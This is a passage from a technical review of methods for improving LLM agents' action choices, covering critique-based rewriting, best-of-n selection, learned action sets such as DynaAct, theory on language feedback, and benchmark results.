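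The critic learns from recorded steps. The model predicts the future before and after seeing how the environment responds, and training moves the earlier prediction towards the later one. The agent learns to imitate the revised actions, so once trained it acts without a critique. The method is therefore a form of fine-tuning, unlike reweighting.

The revised paper compares this method with an ablation that picks the best sampled action instead of rewriting one. On τ-bench's retail tasks with a 7B model, rewriting scored 0.42 and picking scored 0.29. Rewriting's lead was smaller with a 32B model, which fits the idea that a critique adds less when the model proposing the actions is better. The two methods differed little in mathematics.

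However, the ablation tests the claim about sampling only indirectly. It also trains the model on the chosen actions, which changes the policy that later samples come from, so the result doesn't show what a frozen policy could reach with n samples. The ablation may also have done worse because its selector picked the wrong samples, not because good ones were missing. The appendix doesn't include a direct test either, which would freeze the policy, vary n and measure how often the samples include an action as good as the rewritten one.

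Another comparison, in an earlier version of the paper, shows how a poor selector can look like poor exploration. An older method, NLRL, considers up to eight actions and also evaluates them in words. It scored 0.25 on the retail tasks with the 7B model, while rewriting scored 0.42. NLRL's evaluations were almost always positive, so they hardly helped to tell good actions from bad ones, and more samples would not have fixed that.

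#### Why words can carry more information than a score

Xu, Nie and colleagues analyse the advantage of written feedback mathematically in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2026). In one example, a learner must find a hidden solution with L steps, each with S possible versions. The researchers bound the problem's difficulty for different kinds of feedback. The last column applies their formulas to L = 4 and S = 10, leaving out constant factors.

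| Feedback after each attempt | Difficulty grows as | Four steps, ten versions |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is correct | S^L | 10,000 |
| Position of the first wrong step | S · L | 40 |
| Correction of the first wrong step | L | 4 |
| The full solution | constant | 1 |

Most of the reduction comes from knowing where the first mistake is, which doesn't require a written correction. An accurate value function for unfinished solutions can provide the same information, so choosing step by step also avoids the exponential growth. A written correction further reduces the number from 40 to 4, because the learner no longer has to try each version of the wrong step.

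Xu and colleagues assume in their analysis that the feedback is informative and correct on average, and that the learner can interpret it. A critique by the model that made the mistake may not meet those conditions. If the model in the customer service example had overlooked the rule about changing an order, it could have approved the mistake in its critique.

### What each remedy changes

Prompting a model for several different actions changes which candidates it produces without retraining it. Suppose a policy gives one wrong action a probability of 90%, another wrong action 9% and the right one 1%. Three independent samples include the right action only about 3% of the time, but a list of the model's three most likely actions always includes it. If the right action ranked tenth, neither approach would help much. Every list also includes weaker alternatives. In *Best-of-Q*, a random pick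 from the list did no worse than the 7B model's single action, but for the larger models it scored more than ten points lower, and the selector had to make up that gap before it brought any benefit.

The way a program extracts an action from the model also affects the success rate. Yan and colleagues tried two ways of getting one action per step from Qwen-1.5-7B in ALFWorld. Choosing among the valid actions according to the probabilities the model assigned them solved no tasks, while letting the model write freely and converting its text into a valid action solved 19%.

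A learned action set replaces the model's own proposals with proposals from a larger collection. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DynaAct*, built such a collection for reasoning problems. Llama-3.1-70B read 24,652 problems and extracted 40,822 short instructions, such as "assess modern assumptions". At each step of a new problem, the program selects five of them by building up the set A with the highest value of

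0.9 · log Σ exp(e(s) · e(a)) + 0.1 · (sum of each action's distance to its nearest neighbour in A)

Here e(s) and e(a) are learned embeddings of the situation and the action, and their product approximates a Q value. The first term favours useful instructions, and the second penalises near-duplicates. A tree search then estimates the value of each of the five, and a frozen Llama-3.1-8B writes the next step following the best one.

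On the MATH-500 benchmark, DynaAct solved 61.0% of problems. A similar search with five handwritten types of action solved 54.2%, and one in which the model generated its own sub-questions solved 51.6%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, DynaAct's lead over the best alternative was apparently one question. The systems also differ in other ways, including how they pick the final answer, so the action set may not account for the whole gap on MATH-500. DynaAct can give the 8B model an approach it would not have proposed, but the model still has to carry it out.

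Rewriting goes further because it can produce an action that the base policy would almost never sample. It therefore loses the limit on harm described earlier, that choosing among n samples makes no output more than n times as likely. A mistaken critique can turn a good action into a bad one. To guard against this, a program can keep the original action as a candidate and let a value function choose between it and the rewrite.

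Using a stronger proposer, which improves the candidates themselves, had the largest effect in these experiments. The 72B model solved 69.1% of the WebVoyager tasks without a selector, while the 7B model reached at most 55.7% with any of the selectors. *Best-of-Q* lists the 72B model at nearly seven times the price per token. Adding a Q-function to the 72B model raised its success rate to 76.6%, so a selector still helped with the stronger proposer.
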